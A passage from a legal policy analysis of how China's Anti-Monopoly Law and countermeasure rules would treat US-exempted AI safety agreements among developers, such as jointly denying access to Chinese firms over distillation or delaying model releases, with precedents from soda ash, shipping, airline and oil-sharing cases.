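Article 17 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide markets, limit output or sales, restrict the development of new technologies or products, or carry out joint boycotts. SAMR can prohibit other types of agreement.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Provisions on the Prohibition of Monopoly Agreements* (2023) prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit sales of a particular product model, restrict investment in new technology, or jointly refuse to supply a particular business. The provisions treat companies that might enter a market as competitors, so American developers could not avoid Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law just by showing that none of them currently sells in China.

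SAMR can infer "concerted action" from similar conduct even without a signed agreement, taking into account whether the companies exchanged information and whether they can reasonably explain the similarity.

### Exemption under Article 20

Article 20 exempts agreements that serve certain purposes, and the companies have to prove that theirs qualifies. The purposes most relevant to AI safety are technological progress, common product standards, and public interests "such as energy conservation, environmental protection or disaster and social relief". That wording could cover preventing a biological attack. The companies must also prove that the agreement will not substantially restrict competition and can benefit consumers.

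When SAMR considers an exemption, the provisions require it to examine whether the agreement causes the claimed benefit and is necessary for it. Consumers count as benefiting if they gain in price, quality or variety. This test suits an agreement on washing machines better than an AI safety agreement, whose main benefit is preventing a disaster such as a pandemic.

One purpose, protecting "legitimate interests in foreign trade", does not require proof of consumer benefit. American developers might argue that protecting their models from theft qualifies. But the clause seems better suited to Chinese exporters, and SAMR is unlikely to use it to protect an American boycott of Chinese companies.

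### No approval in advance

Companies cannot apply to SAMR for an exemption before they act. Under the provisions, SAMR grants an exemption by closing an investigation with a reasoned decision. It must investigate again if a major change means the agreement no longer qualifies. Officials may be willing to discuss a plan informally, but the provisions do not make their answer binding.

China once considered a more formal procedure. In May 2016, one of SAMR's predecessors published draft guidelines on exemptions, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition law developments in East Asia* (2016) describes as a procedural framework. According to Mok's *Anti-monopoly Commission of the State Council, Guidelines on the General Conditions* (2016), the draft defined an "application for exemption". The draft does not appear to have taken effect.

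The safe harbor that SAMR introduced on February 1, 2026 does not protect safety agreements between competing AI developers either. It covers only vertical agreements, such as those between a manufacturer and its distributors, and does not give even those absolute immunity (Jones Day, *China's Safe Harbor for Vertical Monopoly Agreements Finally Lands*, 2026).

Companies must, however, notify large mergers and wait for a decision. The legal term for these deals, "concentration", also covers gaining control of another company by contract, so developers that set up a jointly controlled testing company might have to notify it. They would at least get a decision in advance, though it might be a prohibition, like the one China issued against the P3 shipping alliance in 2014.

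### How an investigation would proceed

Anyone can report a suspected monopoly agreement, and SAMR must investigate if the report is in writing and includes evidence. A Chinese AI company that lost access to American models could therefore trigger an investigation. SAMR can search business premises in China, copy records and seize evidence. Before imposing a penalty, it must tell the companies under investigation its reasons and hear their response, and they can challenge the decision in court. The law sets no deadline for these investigations, though it does for merger reviews.

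Companies can ask SAMR to suspend an investigation in return for commitments. The provisions rule this out for price-fixing, limits on output or sales, and market division, but not for boycotts or restrictions on new technology. The developers in the access-denial agreement could therefore seek a suspension, while those in the release-delay agreement could not if SAMR treated the delay as a limit on sales. The obvious commitment in an access-denial case would be to reopen the accounts, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

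The first company to report its own agreement can escape punishment entirely or have its penalty reduced by at least 80%, and the second can receive a reduction of 30% to 50%. The developer with the most business in China would have the strongest reason to report first.

### Fines and other liability

If companies have carried out a prohibited agreement, SAMR confiscates their unlawful gains and fines each of them 1% to 10% of its turnover in the previous year. If a company had no turnover that year, SAMR can fine it up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). It can also fine personally responsible executives up to 1 million yuan. The same percentages apply to a company that organizes an agreement between others or gives substantial help, so a body that ran the scheme for the developers could also be liable.

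The 2022 amendment, which took effect that August, lets SAMR set the fine at two to five times the normal amount if the circumstances, impact and consequences are all extremely serious. In theory, a fine could reach half a company's annual turnover.

The law does not specify whether turnover means worldwide or Chinese sales. In its largest case, in 2021, SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its Chinese sales. On that basis, a developer that sells nothing in China might be fined no more than 5 million yuan, or 25 million with the highest multiplier. Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from customers in China in 2024, mostly from companies advertising to buyers abroad. If SAMR counted all of it, the normal range of fines would be $180 million to $1.8 billion. If SAMR used worldwide turnover, a developer with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $5 billion before any multiplier,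 although China would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no assets there.

Companies that suffer losses can sue for damages, and prosecutors can bring a civil case if the agreement harms the public interest.

### Is a joint refusal to serve Chinese companies a boycott?

The access-denial agreement fits the ban on boycotts almost exactly, because the developers would jointly refuse to supply particular businesses.

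The developers would first argue that they are stopping misuse, not excluding a competitor. Distillation is a standard technique when a developer uses its own models or has permission, but the American companies object to rivals that do it covertly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest covert distillation campaign against it so far, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

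Chinese law gives this argument some support. According to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*, the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, added offenses that include the misuse of data. One provision prohibits companies from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by evading technical protections. An American developer could argue that this provision covers the use of a network of fake accounts to obtain its data.

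There is also some official unease in Beijing about Chinese companies' use of American models. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September a Chinese regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. But that concern is about Chinese data leaving the country, and would not lead SAMR to approve a foreign boycott. SAMR could also respond, as the Court of Justice did to the Slovak banks, that companies should report unlawful conduct to the authorities instead of punishing it together.

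On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to an advisory in which three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). SAMR, not the ministry, enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law, but Article 4 puts that work under Communist Party leadership, so SAMR is unlikely to take the opposite position.

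An intellectual property defense also seems weak. Article 68 exempts the lawful exercise of intellectual property rights, but not their abuse to restrict competition. Developers often prohibit distillation through their terms of service, which are contracts rather than intellectual property rights. Even a company with a clear right to refuse a customer would have to explain why it needed its rivals' agreement to do so.

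SAMR would have to show that the refusal restricts competition in China. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of a new flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have introduced those safeguards separately, but if they had agreed on them, the delay would be good evidence of harm.

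The developers could reply that Chinese companies do not seem to depend on American suppliers, citing figures from Chinese state media. Chen and Li report that Chinese models had led American ones in weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for 19 weeks in a row. However, OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and usage does not show how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models.

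An Article 20 exemption would be difficult to obtain. The best argument for one is that safeguards do not reliably carry over to a distilled model, as Just Security notes. If the Chinese developer publishes the model for download, others can easily remove any safeguards that remain. A weapon built with the model's help could kill people in China as well as in America. But the developers would have to explain why they were excluding Chinese companies in particular, and their industry body has told Congress that distillation is narrowing the American lead.

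The July 2026 bill makes this problem worse. To use the US exemption, developers would have to prove that their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk, and the first risk on the U.S. Senate list is that a "covered nation" such as China might steal or distill a model. The stronger their proof of that purpose in an American court, the more evidence SAMR would have that they set out to exclude Chinese companies. The bill would keep their notice to DOJ confidential, but not necessarily the evidence presented at a trial.

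The developers could reduce this conflict by defining the target by behavior. An agreement to close any account that sends a certain pattern of automated queries, whoever owns it, looks more like a security rule and less like a boycott. It could still qualify under the US bill's provision on unauthorized access, which applies regardless of nationality if the access creates one of the listed dangers. The developers would have a more credible case under Article 20, but the risk under Chinese law would remain because most of the accounts might still be Chinese.

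Avoiding a joint decision would be safer still. Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services since September 2025, wherever they operate. SAMR could still accuse a company acting alone of abusing a dominant position by refusing to deal without justification. But it would first have to prove dominance, which is hard if the company does not sell in China.

### Delays and information sharing

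The **release-delay agreement** could breach two of the bans in Article 17. Withholding a model limits sales, and pausing training, which the US bill would also allow, restricts the development of new technology. But SAMR has little reason to act against a general delay, because Chinese customers cannot officially buy most of the models and Chinese developers would gain 90 days to catch up.

That would change if the delay were aimed at China. Just Security describes a plan in which developers would coordinate to release powerful models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies have to wait longer to distill them. SAMR could reasonably treat such a delay as a temporary boycott. Developers that want a delay for testing should therefore apply it to all outside customers and not give distillation as a reason for it.

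The **information-sharing agreement** is lawful in itself if the companies exchange only technical security data. However, if one developer circulates a list of suspicious accounts and three others close them the same afternoon, SAMR could infer concerted action from the exchange of information and the similar conduct. Each developer should check the data against its own records, decide for itself and record its reasons. The shared data should describe methods of attack and should not include recommendations about which companies to refuse.

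### Competition cases in the trade dispute

SAMR has investigated several large American companies since relations over trade and chips worsened in late 2024.

| Company | Opened | Legal ground | What the US had just done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | December 9, 2024 | Suspected breach of the Anti-Monopoly Law and of conditions on a 2020 merger | Tightened chip export controls a week earlier | Preliminary finding of a violation on September 15, 2025, with further investigation |
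| Google | February 4, 2025 | Suspected breach of the Anti-Monopoly Law, without details | Imposed a 10% tariff that day | Dropped by September 2025, according to the *Financial Times* |
| DuPont | April 4, 2025 | Suspected breach by its Chinese subsidiary | Announced much higher tariffs two days earlier | Suspended on July 22, 2025 |
| Qualcomm | October 10, 2025 | Buying the Israeli chip designer Autotalks without notifying SAMR | Extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September | No published penalty |

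Many American officials and analysts regard these cases as bargaining tools. SAMR announced its finding against Nvidia during US-China trade talks in Madrid, and the US Treasury secretary complained about the timing. Stronger evidence came after Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, 2025, when the White House said China had agreed to take steps to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including antitrust cases. Governments do not normally include competition cases in trade deals if they are concerned only with the companies' conduct.

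China officially says that SAMR was applying the law. In the Qualcomm case, the legal basis was solid. The deal was too small to require notification automatically, but the 2022 amendment lets SAMR demand notification anyway. SAMR said that it had demanded this in March 2024, that Qualcomm completed the purchase in June 2025 without notifying it, and that Qualcomm had admitted these facts. European or American authorities would also object if a company ignored such an instruction.

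SAMR may have a valid case and choose to open it when the government needs leverage. This makes the risk to AI developers harder to predict from the law alone. SAMR could leave an agreement unchallenged for a year, then open a case during a tariff dispute. It could also drop a case it would have won because of a trade deal.

The Nvidia case also shows how a company can face conflicting demands from two governments. China approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on seven conditions. Two are confidential, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). The public ones required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, but US export controls later prevented it from selling them its best chips. On December 2, 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that Nvidia had also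 promised not to move critical technology to the United States. He did not say which technology, or whether the promise still applied.

### Which companies are exposed?

SAMR does not appear to have opened a case against an American AI developer over safety or distillation. If it did, the pressure would fall very unevenly:

| Company | Business connected with China | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does not offer its models there. Microsoft is a major investor and sells them | Low directly, higher through Microsoft |
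| Anthropic | Does not offer its models there. Amazon and Google are investors and sell them | Low directly, higher through partners |
| SpaceXAI | Little known AI business there. Elon Musk also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai | Low directly, but Tesla offers an indirect target |
| Google | Sells advertising to Chinese exporters, licenses Android apps to Chinese phone makers and employs staff in China | High |
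| Microsoft | Sells software and cloud services in China and has research staff there | High |
| Amazon | Offers cloud services through Chinese partners and relies on Chinese merchants in its online store | High |
| Meta | Sells advertising to Chinese companies | High |

SAMR could not fine Tesla for an agreement that Tesla did not join. But Tesla made about a fifth of its 2024 revenue in China and depends on permits there, so Musk would have to consider how the Chinese government might react outside competition enforcement.

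AI developers without Chinese customers still depend on supplies that China could interrupt. Nvidia provides many of their chips, and their data centers contain Chinese batteries and electrical equipment. Export controls would be a more direct way for China to interrupt these supplies than a competition case.

China can also apply pressure through merger reviews. A deal generally needs Chinese approval if at least two of the companies each have more than 800 million yuan of sales in China and their combined sales are large enough. Acquisitions by Google or Microsoft could often meet this test, but those by OpenAI or Anthropic rarely would. A full review can last 180 days, excluding any time when SAMR pauses it. In 2018, Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP after waiting nearly two years for China's consent. Before signing an access-denial agreement, each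 company should list every deal that it, its major investors or its main suppliers may need SAMR to approve.

Companies' uneven exposure to Chinese enforcement could defeat the agreement even if China imposed no fines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other developers' models through their cloud services, so the agreement would leave a large gap if they stayed out. China would need to deter only one of them from joining, because a Chinese company could distill any model that remained available.

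### China's rules against foreign measures

China may have more convenient ways to retaliate than competition law. In April 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Order 834 on supply chains and Order 835 on foreign laws that reach into China. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) explains that the orders cover sanctions, export controls and other measures, including "discriminatory de-risking", and that China can retaliate against foreign companies that carry out those measures. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) notes that the orders mostly organize and expand powers China has built up since 2020.

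One of those older powers, the Unreliable Entity List, already covers private boycotts. The Ministry of Commerce can list a foreign company that cuts off normal transactions with Chinese companies or discriminates against them, and can then restrict its trade, investment and staff travel. On the day SAMR opened the Google case, the ministry listed PVH, Calvin Klein's owner, after investigating it for boycotting Xinjiang cotton. The ministry did not have to define a market or prove harm to competition.

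Order 835 targets the acts of foreign states. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes these acts as measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organizations. The order provides for a "malicious entity list", injunctions and civil claims, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026). The European Chamber of Commerce in China has criticized the order's vague language and the discretion it gives officials (South China Morning Post, *How China reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*).

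The US exemption would permit an access-denial agreement but not require one, so the developers could argue that they were not carrying out a foreign state's measure. This would be harder to argue if they had acted on the September advisory, which recommended defenses against distillation. The advisory would help them under the Anti-Monopoly Law because it offers an innocent explanation for why several companies tightened access at the same time, but the same explanation could suggest that they were carrying out American policy, which would hurt them under Order 835.

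A US law ordering each developer to refuse named Chinese companies would have a similar effect. It would not put the developers in breach of Article 17, but complying would be close to what Order 835 was written to punish. In July, the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures over possible American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026)). When the US government ordered civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry promised "all necessary measures" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). A company with substantial Chinese business would have to weigh that threat against the penalty for disobeying the US law.

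## What happened abroad to agreements the United States had exempted

Congress has often exempted agreements between competitors from antitrust law, usually for exporters or for industries that work across borders. The pulp exporters in *Wood Pulp* had such an exemption, but it did not protect them in Europe. Five other agreements, in soda ash, shipping, aviation and oil, had different kinds of US protection. Some foreign authorities rejected the agreements outright, others demanded changes, and the European Commission gave the oil companies an exemption of its own.

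### ANSAC in Europe, India and South Africa

Soda ash is used mainly to make glass. American companies mine natural soda ash, mostly in Wyoming, far more cheaply than European companies can make synthetic soda ash. In 1983 the six American producers agreed to sell nearly all their exports through one company, the American Natural Soda Ash Corporation (ANSAC), which would set prices and give each member a fair share of the tonnage. ANSAC was registered with the FTC under the Webb-Pomerene Act. When a cargo terminal operator sued the producers, a US appeals court held in 1992 that the Act's antitrust exemption protected them.

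ANSAC sought permission before selling in the European Community, notifying its agreement to the Commission on December 9, 1988. It argued that joint selling would increase competition. Solvay had almost 60% of the Community market and ICI over 90% of sales in the UK and Ireland, and ANSAC claimed that only the American producers together were strong enough to break in. It added that natural soda ash contains less chloride, which pollutes the environment if glassmakers do not remove it.

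The European Commission refused an exemption two years later in its *Commission Decision of 19 December 1990 relating to a proceeding* (1991). Two of the producers had already sold soda ash in Britain on their own, so they could evidently compete with each other there. ANSAC expected to sell about 200,000 tonnes, which one or two members could easily have supplied. Its own forecasts showed that it would charge slightly more than the producers would have charged separately. The glassmakers who testified wanted a reliable second supplier but had no particular preference for ANSAC. The Commission accepted that natural soda ash was cleaner, which was a reason to import it but did not justify selling it jointly.

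The Commission had repeatedly offered to consider a smaller agreement to share storage and transport, which would have delivered the cost savings ANSAC said it wanted, but ANSAC declined. On the day it ruled against ANSAC, the Commission also prohibited exclusionary rebates by the European producers Solvay and ICI, so it was not simply protecting European producers. It did not fine ANSAC, which had not yet begun joint sales in the Community.

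ANSAC also faced legal challenges in India and South Africa. In India, domestic producers persuaded the competition authority of the time to block its shipments in 1996. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in 2002 because the authority had no power to stop imports under the old law, which India has since replaced. In South Africa, a producer from Botswana complained in 1999. ANSAC took disputes over jurisdiction and the evidence it could present to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which ruled in 2005. ANSAC settled in 2008, admitting price-fixing, paying about 9.7 million rand (roughly $1 million) and agreeing to stop joint sales there.

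### The Trans-Atlantic Conference Agreement

Shipping lines have their own exemption. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, US antitrust law does not apply to an agreement that the lines have filed with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), an independent regulator, and that has taken effect. Under the current version, the U.S. Code's *Exemption from antitrust laws*, if a court or agency later removes the protection, the lines keep it for the period before the removal. The exemption also covers agreements about the land journey at the foreign end of a shipment.

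On July 5, 1994, fifteen shipping lines asked the European Commission to exempt the Trans-Atlantic Conference Agreement (TACA), which covered container traffic between northern Europe and the United States. Unlike ANSAC, they did not wait for an answer before putting the agreement into effect on October 24, the earliest date US law allowed. Five days earlier, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 October 1994 relating to a proceeding* (1994) had prohibited the agreement's predecessor.

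The lines fixed common rates for the sea crossing and for inland transport within the Community, and restricted the contracts that each line could sign individually with customers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 September 1998 relating to a proceeding* (1999) also describes an independent enforcement body that had unlimited access to the lines' business documents and could fine a line $100,000 to $150,000 for breaking the agreement. AI developers who wanted to verify a joint pause might design a similar body.

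The US exemption did not give the lines complete freedom at home either. In early 1995 the FMC agreed to end several investigations if the lines changed parts of the agreement and returned to their 1994 rates, at an estimated cost of $60 million to $70 million.

The US exemption conflicted with EU law only in part, because since 1986 the EU had also exempted groups of shipping lines that set common ocean rates. In its 1998 decision the Commission left those rates alone and prohibited other terms, including the fixing of inland prices. Congress had exempted such agreements on foreign land transport. The Commission fined the lines €273 million in total for abusing a collective dominant position, not for the prohibited terms as such. About 90% of that was for inducing potential competitors to join the group. Sea-Land was the only American company fined.

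The lines avoided the fines but lost most of their arguments about the agreement itself. In September 2003, the Court of First Instance of the European Communities upheld the refusal of an exemption and most of the findings about customer contracts (*The Court has set aside record fines totalling EUR 273 million*, 2003). It annulled the finding on inducements because the Commission had not proved that they were the reason Hanjin and Hyundai joined, and had not let the lines comment on its reading of the key documents. It canceled most of the remaining fines because the lines had notified the agreement, which gave them immunity under the EU's shipping rules. The court also saw no abuse in the lines' exchange of information, since that information was public in the United States.

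AI developers who told the Commission about a release delay and then began the delay without waiting for a response would probably fare worse. They would have no automatic immunity from fines, because the notification system ended in 2004.

The lines eventually got an exemption after notifying a revised, narrower agreement, which the Commission approved in November 2002 (European Commission 2003). The EU ended its general exemption for such shipping groups in October 2008.

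### China's prohibition of the P3 network

The next shipping case shows that approval in two major jurisdictions may achieve little if a third refuses. On June 18, 2013, the world's three largest container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, announced the P3 Network, an alliance that would pool about 250 ships on routes linking Asia, Europe and North America. A joint center would run the ships, while each company would keep its own sales staff and set its own prices.

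The US protection was again the Shipping Act exemption. The FMC asked for more information in December 2013, then let the agreement take effect on March 24, 2014, with one commissioner dissenting. The FMC thought the network was unlikely to raise transport costs or reduce services unreasonably, but ordered extra reports so that it could react if this changed, according to Professional Mariner's *U.S. approves P3 Network vessel sharing agreement* (2014).

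In the EU, the companies assessed the agreement themselves and then held voluntary talks with the Commission (CMA CGM, 2014). On June 3 a Commission spokesman said that it did not intend to open proceedings "at this stage" but would intervene if necessary (Foo, 2014, *EU Antitrust Regulators Will Not Probe Maersk Alliance*). The Commission had not approved the agreement, but its statement was enough for the companies to continue.

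China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which then handled merger reviews, prohibited the network two weeks later. It treated the joint center as a merger that needed its consent. The companies had filed on September 18, 2013, but the ministry did not accept their documents as complete until December 19, and it then took the full 180 days to decide.

MOFCOM (2014) distinguished P3 from ordinary shipping alliances, whose members swap space but keep operating their own ships. The P3 center would manage all the ships, divide the costs and dispose of unused space, so the ministry called the network a "compact association". The three companies together had 46.7% of capacity between Asia and Europe. The ministry expected they could squeeze smaller lines, harm the companies that ship goods, and force ports to accept lower fees. It found the last remedies they proposed, submitted eight days before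 the deadline, unconvincing on both the law and the facts.

The companies abandoned the whole network on the day of China's decision, including the transatlantic route, which did not touch any Chinese port (Maersk's *The P3 Network will not be implemented following decision by China* (2014)). The Federal Maritime Commission noted in its *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014) that its own decision remained in effect unless the companies withdrew the agreement, which by then was of no use to them.

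Observers disagreed about China's motives. William Doyle, a commissioner at the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), attributed the ban to competition concerns in *Commissioner Doyle on P3 Final Decision* (2014) and said China had held to a limit of 30% of a trade route. P3 would have had about 23% on each of the two routes that the FMC reviewed, and the FMC had no jurisdiction over Asia–Europe. Skadden's *Navigating Chinese Merger Control* (2014) described a familiar mixture of competition and national economic concerns. The published decision fits Skadden's view better, because it mentions the development of ports but no 30% limit. Still, a 46.7% share would worry many competition authorities.

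The result came despite contact between the governments. The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) had invited its EU and Chinese counterparts to Washington in December 2013 to discuss shipping regulation. The Chinese delegation came from the Ministry of Transport, according to the FMC's *FMC Convenes Global Regulatory Summit with Officials from China and European Commission*, but the Ministry of Commerce made the decision.

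Maersk and MSC replaced P3 with 2M, a looser vessel-sharing agreement without the joint center. The FMC finished reviewing it in October 2014 (Federal Maritime Commission, *2M Agreement Clears FMC Regulatory Review*, 2014), and China did not stop it from starting in January 2015.

### Transatlantic airline alliances

Many governments limit foreign ownership of airlines, so airlines from different countries often cannot merge and form alliances instead. In the closest kind, the partners set fares and schedules together and share the revenue, so it doesn't matter to them whose plane a passenger takes. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) can give an alliance immunity from US antitrust law. This immunity protects conduct that could otherwise violate the law by harming competition on prices, output or other features of the service (Moss 2019).

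American Airlines and British Airways tried to form a transatlantic alliance in 1997 and 2001, but regulators refused both times, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Atlantic Joint Business Agreement*. They signed a new agreement with Iberia on August 14, 2008, and Virgin Atlantic complained to the European Commission in January 2009. In July 2010 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the three airlines, and DOT granted immunity subject to its own conditions. The two authorities had been studying alliances together since March 2008 under an annex to the EU–US aviation agreement (*The U.S. and EU Approaches to Global Airline Alliances*). This joint work probably made it easier to reach compatible results.

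The EU commitments lasted ten years and covered six routes, five of them from London. The airlines had to make take-off and landing slots available to rivals and let them sell tickets that included the alliance's connecting flights. Rivals without a comparable frequent-flyer program could also join the alliance's programs.

These commitments were due to expire in 2020, and the UK was preparing to leave the EU's competition system. The CMA therefore opened its own investigation in October 2018, as it explains in *Investigation of the Atlantic Joint Business Agreement*. When the pandemic delayed the work, the CMA twice imposed interim measures to keep the main EU remedies in place. It closed the case on August 6, 2025, by accepting new commitments, without deciding whether the airlines had broken the law.

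The CMA set out its provisional concerns in its *Notice of intention to accept binding commitments* (2025). It thought the alliance might restrict competition by object, because sharing revenue removes the ordinary incentive to compete. On London–Dallas, American and British Airways were the only airlines with nonstop flights. They argued that passengers gained more convenient schedules and cheaper connections, but the CMA found these benefits overstated. It also refused to count benefits on other routes, because most of the passengers who received them were not those facing less competition.

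Measuring the harm was difficult even with years of ticket data. The CMA gave no weight to the airlines' study. The CMA's alternative analysis, which used American Airlines fares up to 2014, suggested that the alliance and the EU remedies together had lowered ordinary economy fares on two routes and raised premium fares to Dallas. The CMA could not find a suitable comparison for most of the other routes.

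The airlines needed the US immunity, but it did not settle whether their alliance was lawful in Britain. Aer Lingus signed an alliance agreement in 2017 but could not join until December 2020, after DOT had approved its immunity. By then the CMA had added Aer Lingus to its investigation.

To address the harm on each route, the new commitments give rivals slots for flights to Boston, Chicago and Miami. On London–Dallas, the alliance instead promised to carry a minimum number of local passengers each year. The CMA has approved slots for Delta and Virgin Atlantic, which it expects them to use until early 2036.

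### Emergency oil sharing

The main oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 in response to the Arab oil embargo of 1973. They agreed to share supplies in a crisis, defined as a fall in supply of more than 7%, according to the 1981 press report *E.E.C. adopts plan to cut spot oil prices*. Governments could not run this system alone, because oil companies controlled most of the cargoes and knew where they were going. The companies would have to exchange supply data and redirect shipments together, which in normal times could amount to dividing up the market.

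Congress gave the companies a defense in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. It was narrower than the exemption in the July 2026 AI bill because the companies could rely on it only if they followed a voluntary agreement or plan that the government had approved, and officials monitored their meetings and kept records. It was more generous on the burden of proof. If the companies showed that they had met these conditions, a plaintiff who accused them of acting to injure competition had to prove it, whereas developers would have to prove their own good faith under the AI bill.

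The US authority for the system was also temporary. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that it would expire on June 30, 1985, unless lawmakers extended it, which they did. Because of the deadline, Congress had to look at the system again, including weaknesses that *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency*, a GAO report, had already criticized. Among them were errors in the data and the lack of a comprehensive way to settle price disputes.

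The European Commission exempted the oil-sharing system in December 1983 and renewed the exemption in 1994. The American Society of International Law reprinted the 1983 decision as *European Communities* (1984). The Commission had to find that the system met the four conditions of what is now Article 101(3). This was easier than in the other cases because sharing oil during a shortage improves distribution and directly benefits consumers in the worst-hit countries. Governments also needed the companies' help, and the companies could still compete outside the emergency.

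European governments had also helped to design the system the Commission was judging. Every member of the Community except France belonged to the IEA at the time. The decision was therefore more a way of making European competition law consistent with member states' energy policy than a concession to American law.

The exemption is weaker as a precedent because the Commission approved a plan without having seen how the companies would behave under it in a real emergency. The member governments did not activate the sharing system during the disruption of 1979–81 or the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

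### Why the results differed

| Agreement | US protection | Result abroad | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSAC | Webb-Pomerene Act | Refused in the EU, ban overturned in India, penalty in South Africa | 2 years in the EU, 6 in India, 9 in South Africa |
| TACA | Shipping Act | Largely prohibited in the EU, fines annulled | 4 years to the decision, 9 to the judgment |
| P3 | Shipping Act | No EU proceedings, prohibited in China | 9 months in China |
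| American–British Airways alliance | DOT immunity | Allowed with commitments in the EU and UK | 18 months in the EU, nearly 7 years in the UK |
| Emergency oil sharing | Statutory defense | Exempted in the EU | 9 years after the IEA's founding |

The oil system had the clearest public purpose, which governments had defined themselves. The soda ash producers, shipping lines and airlines all claimed that their customers would benefit, but they were pursuing ordinary commercial aims. A public purpose would not have been enough by itself. ANSAC had a fair environmental argument, but it failed because ANSAC's members could have exported the cleaner product without selling it jointly.

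Early contact with foreign authorities did more to limit penalties than to win approval. ANSAC sought approval and waited for a decision, and the Commission refused but did not fine it. The TACA lines notified their agreement but started before getting approval, and the court annulled their fines only after five years of litigation. The P3 companies consulted authorities on three continents, but China still blocked their alliance.

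Safeguards helped when they addressed the harm that concerned the foreign authority. When an airline gives up slots at Heathrow, a rival can use them to compete on the affected route. The FMC's reporting rules for P3 could not address harm to Asia–Europe trade because they applied only to American trade.

Harm in the foreign market explains much of the rest. The CMA concentrated on four routes from London, and China on Asia–Europe, the P3 route where the companies were strongest. That route ends in Europe too, so market share cannot explain why the European Commission did not act against P3. Under EU law, however, the Commission would have had to open a case and prove an infringement, whereas in China the companies needed consent and had to show that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm or served the public interest. China also gave weight to its ports.

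### What carries over to AI agreements

No foreign authority accepted the American protection as a defense in any of the five cases. The oil companies got a European exemption, but through a separate assessment under EU law.

P3 is the most worrying precedent for the release-delay agreement, because a single refusal ended a worldwide plan. If the EU prohibited the delay, the developers would have to release their models in Europe on schedule, and delaying them elsewhere would achieve little.

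The time these cases took is nearly as serious a problem. The fastest formal decision, China's on P3, took nine months, three times as long as the whole 90-day delay. A foreign authority that opened a case on the first day would probably finish long after the delay ended. It could still impose fines then, but it could not usefully demand changes. The CMA did demand changes to an airline alliance, but that alliance has run for more than a decade. Developers would do better to ask authorities about a standing plan well before any model triggers it. The oil companies had such a plan, with a threshold governments set in advance.

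The developers should also seriously consider a smaller agreement if an authority suggests one. ANSAC refused to limit itself to storage and transport, and the Commission used this refusal to show that joint selling was unnecessary. Maersk and MSC gave up the joint center and got most of what they wanted. For AI companies, this might mean sharing and publishing safety test results without also agreeing to a joint delay. The TACA judgment gives some support for publication, since the court did not object to an exchange of information that was already public.

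The comparison with oil has the same weakness as the one with pandemic medicines, because the developers would be creating a shortage instead of relieving one. Most of the authorities in these cases were dealing with prices or capacity, in industries whose economics they understood well. None had to decide how much competition to give up for a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe.

The five cases are even less useful for predicting how regulators would treat the access-denial agreement, because in none of them had the companies combined to exclude customers from one country. China's treatment of P3 is a poor guide here, since all three companies were European and the dispute was about shipping. In the ANSAC cases, a competitor complained in both India and South Africa, which suggests that a competitor's complaint might also start an investigation here.

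A lawyer cannot calculate the odds of a foreign challenge from these cases, because they are well known for having led to decisions, and all but the oil system involved a dispute. Shipping lines have filed many other agreements with the FMC, and the Commerce Department has issued export certificates since the 1980s. Most of those agreements probably never attracted a foreign investigation, often because they were too small to matter abroad. A joint delay by four leading AI developers would not be small, so it would resemble P3 more than a typical export certificate.

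## Which US agency can deal with foreign competition authorities

A US agency can explain to a foreign authority why Congress passed the exemption, supply evidence of the danger and argue that a prohibition would harm American interests. All of this is more credible from a government than from four companies with something to gain. However, the agency cannot make the foreign authority accept the exemption.

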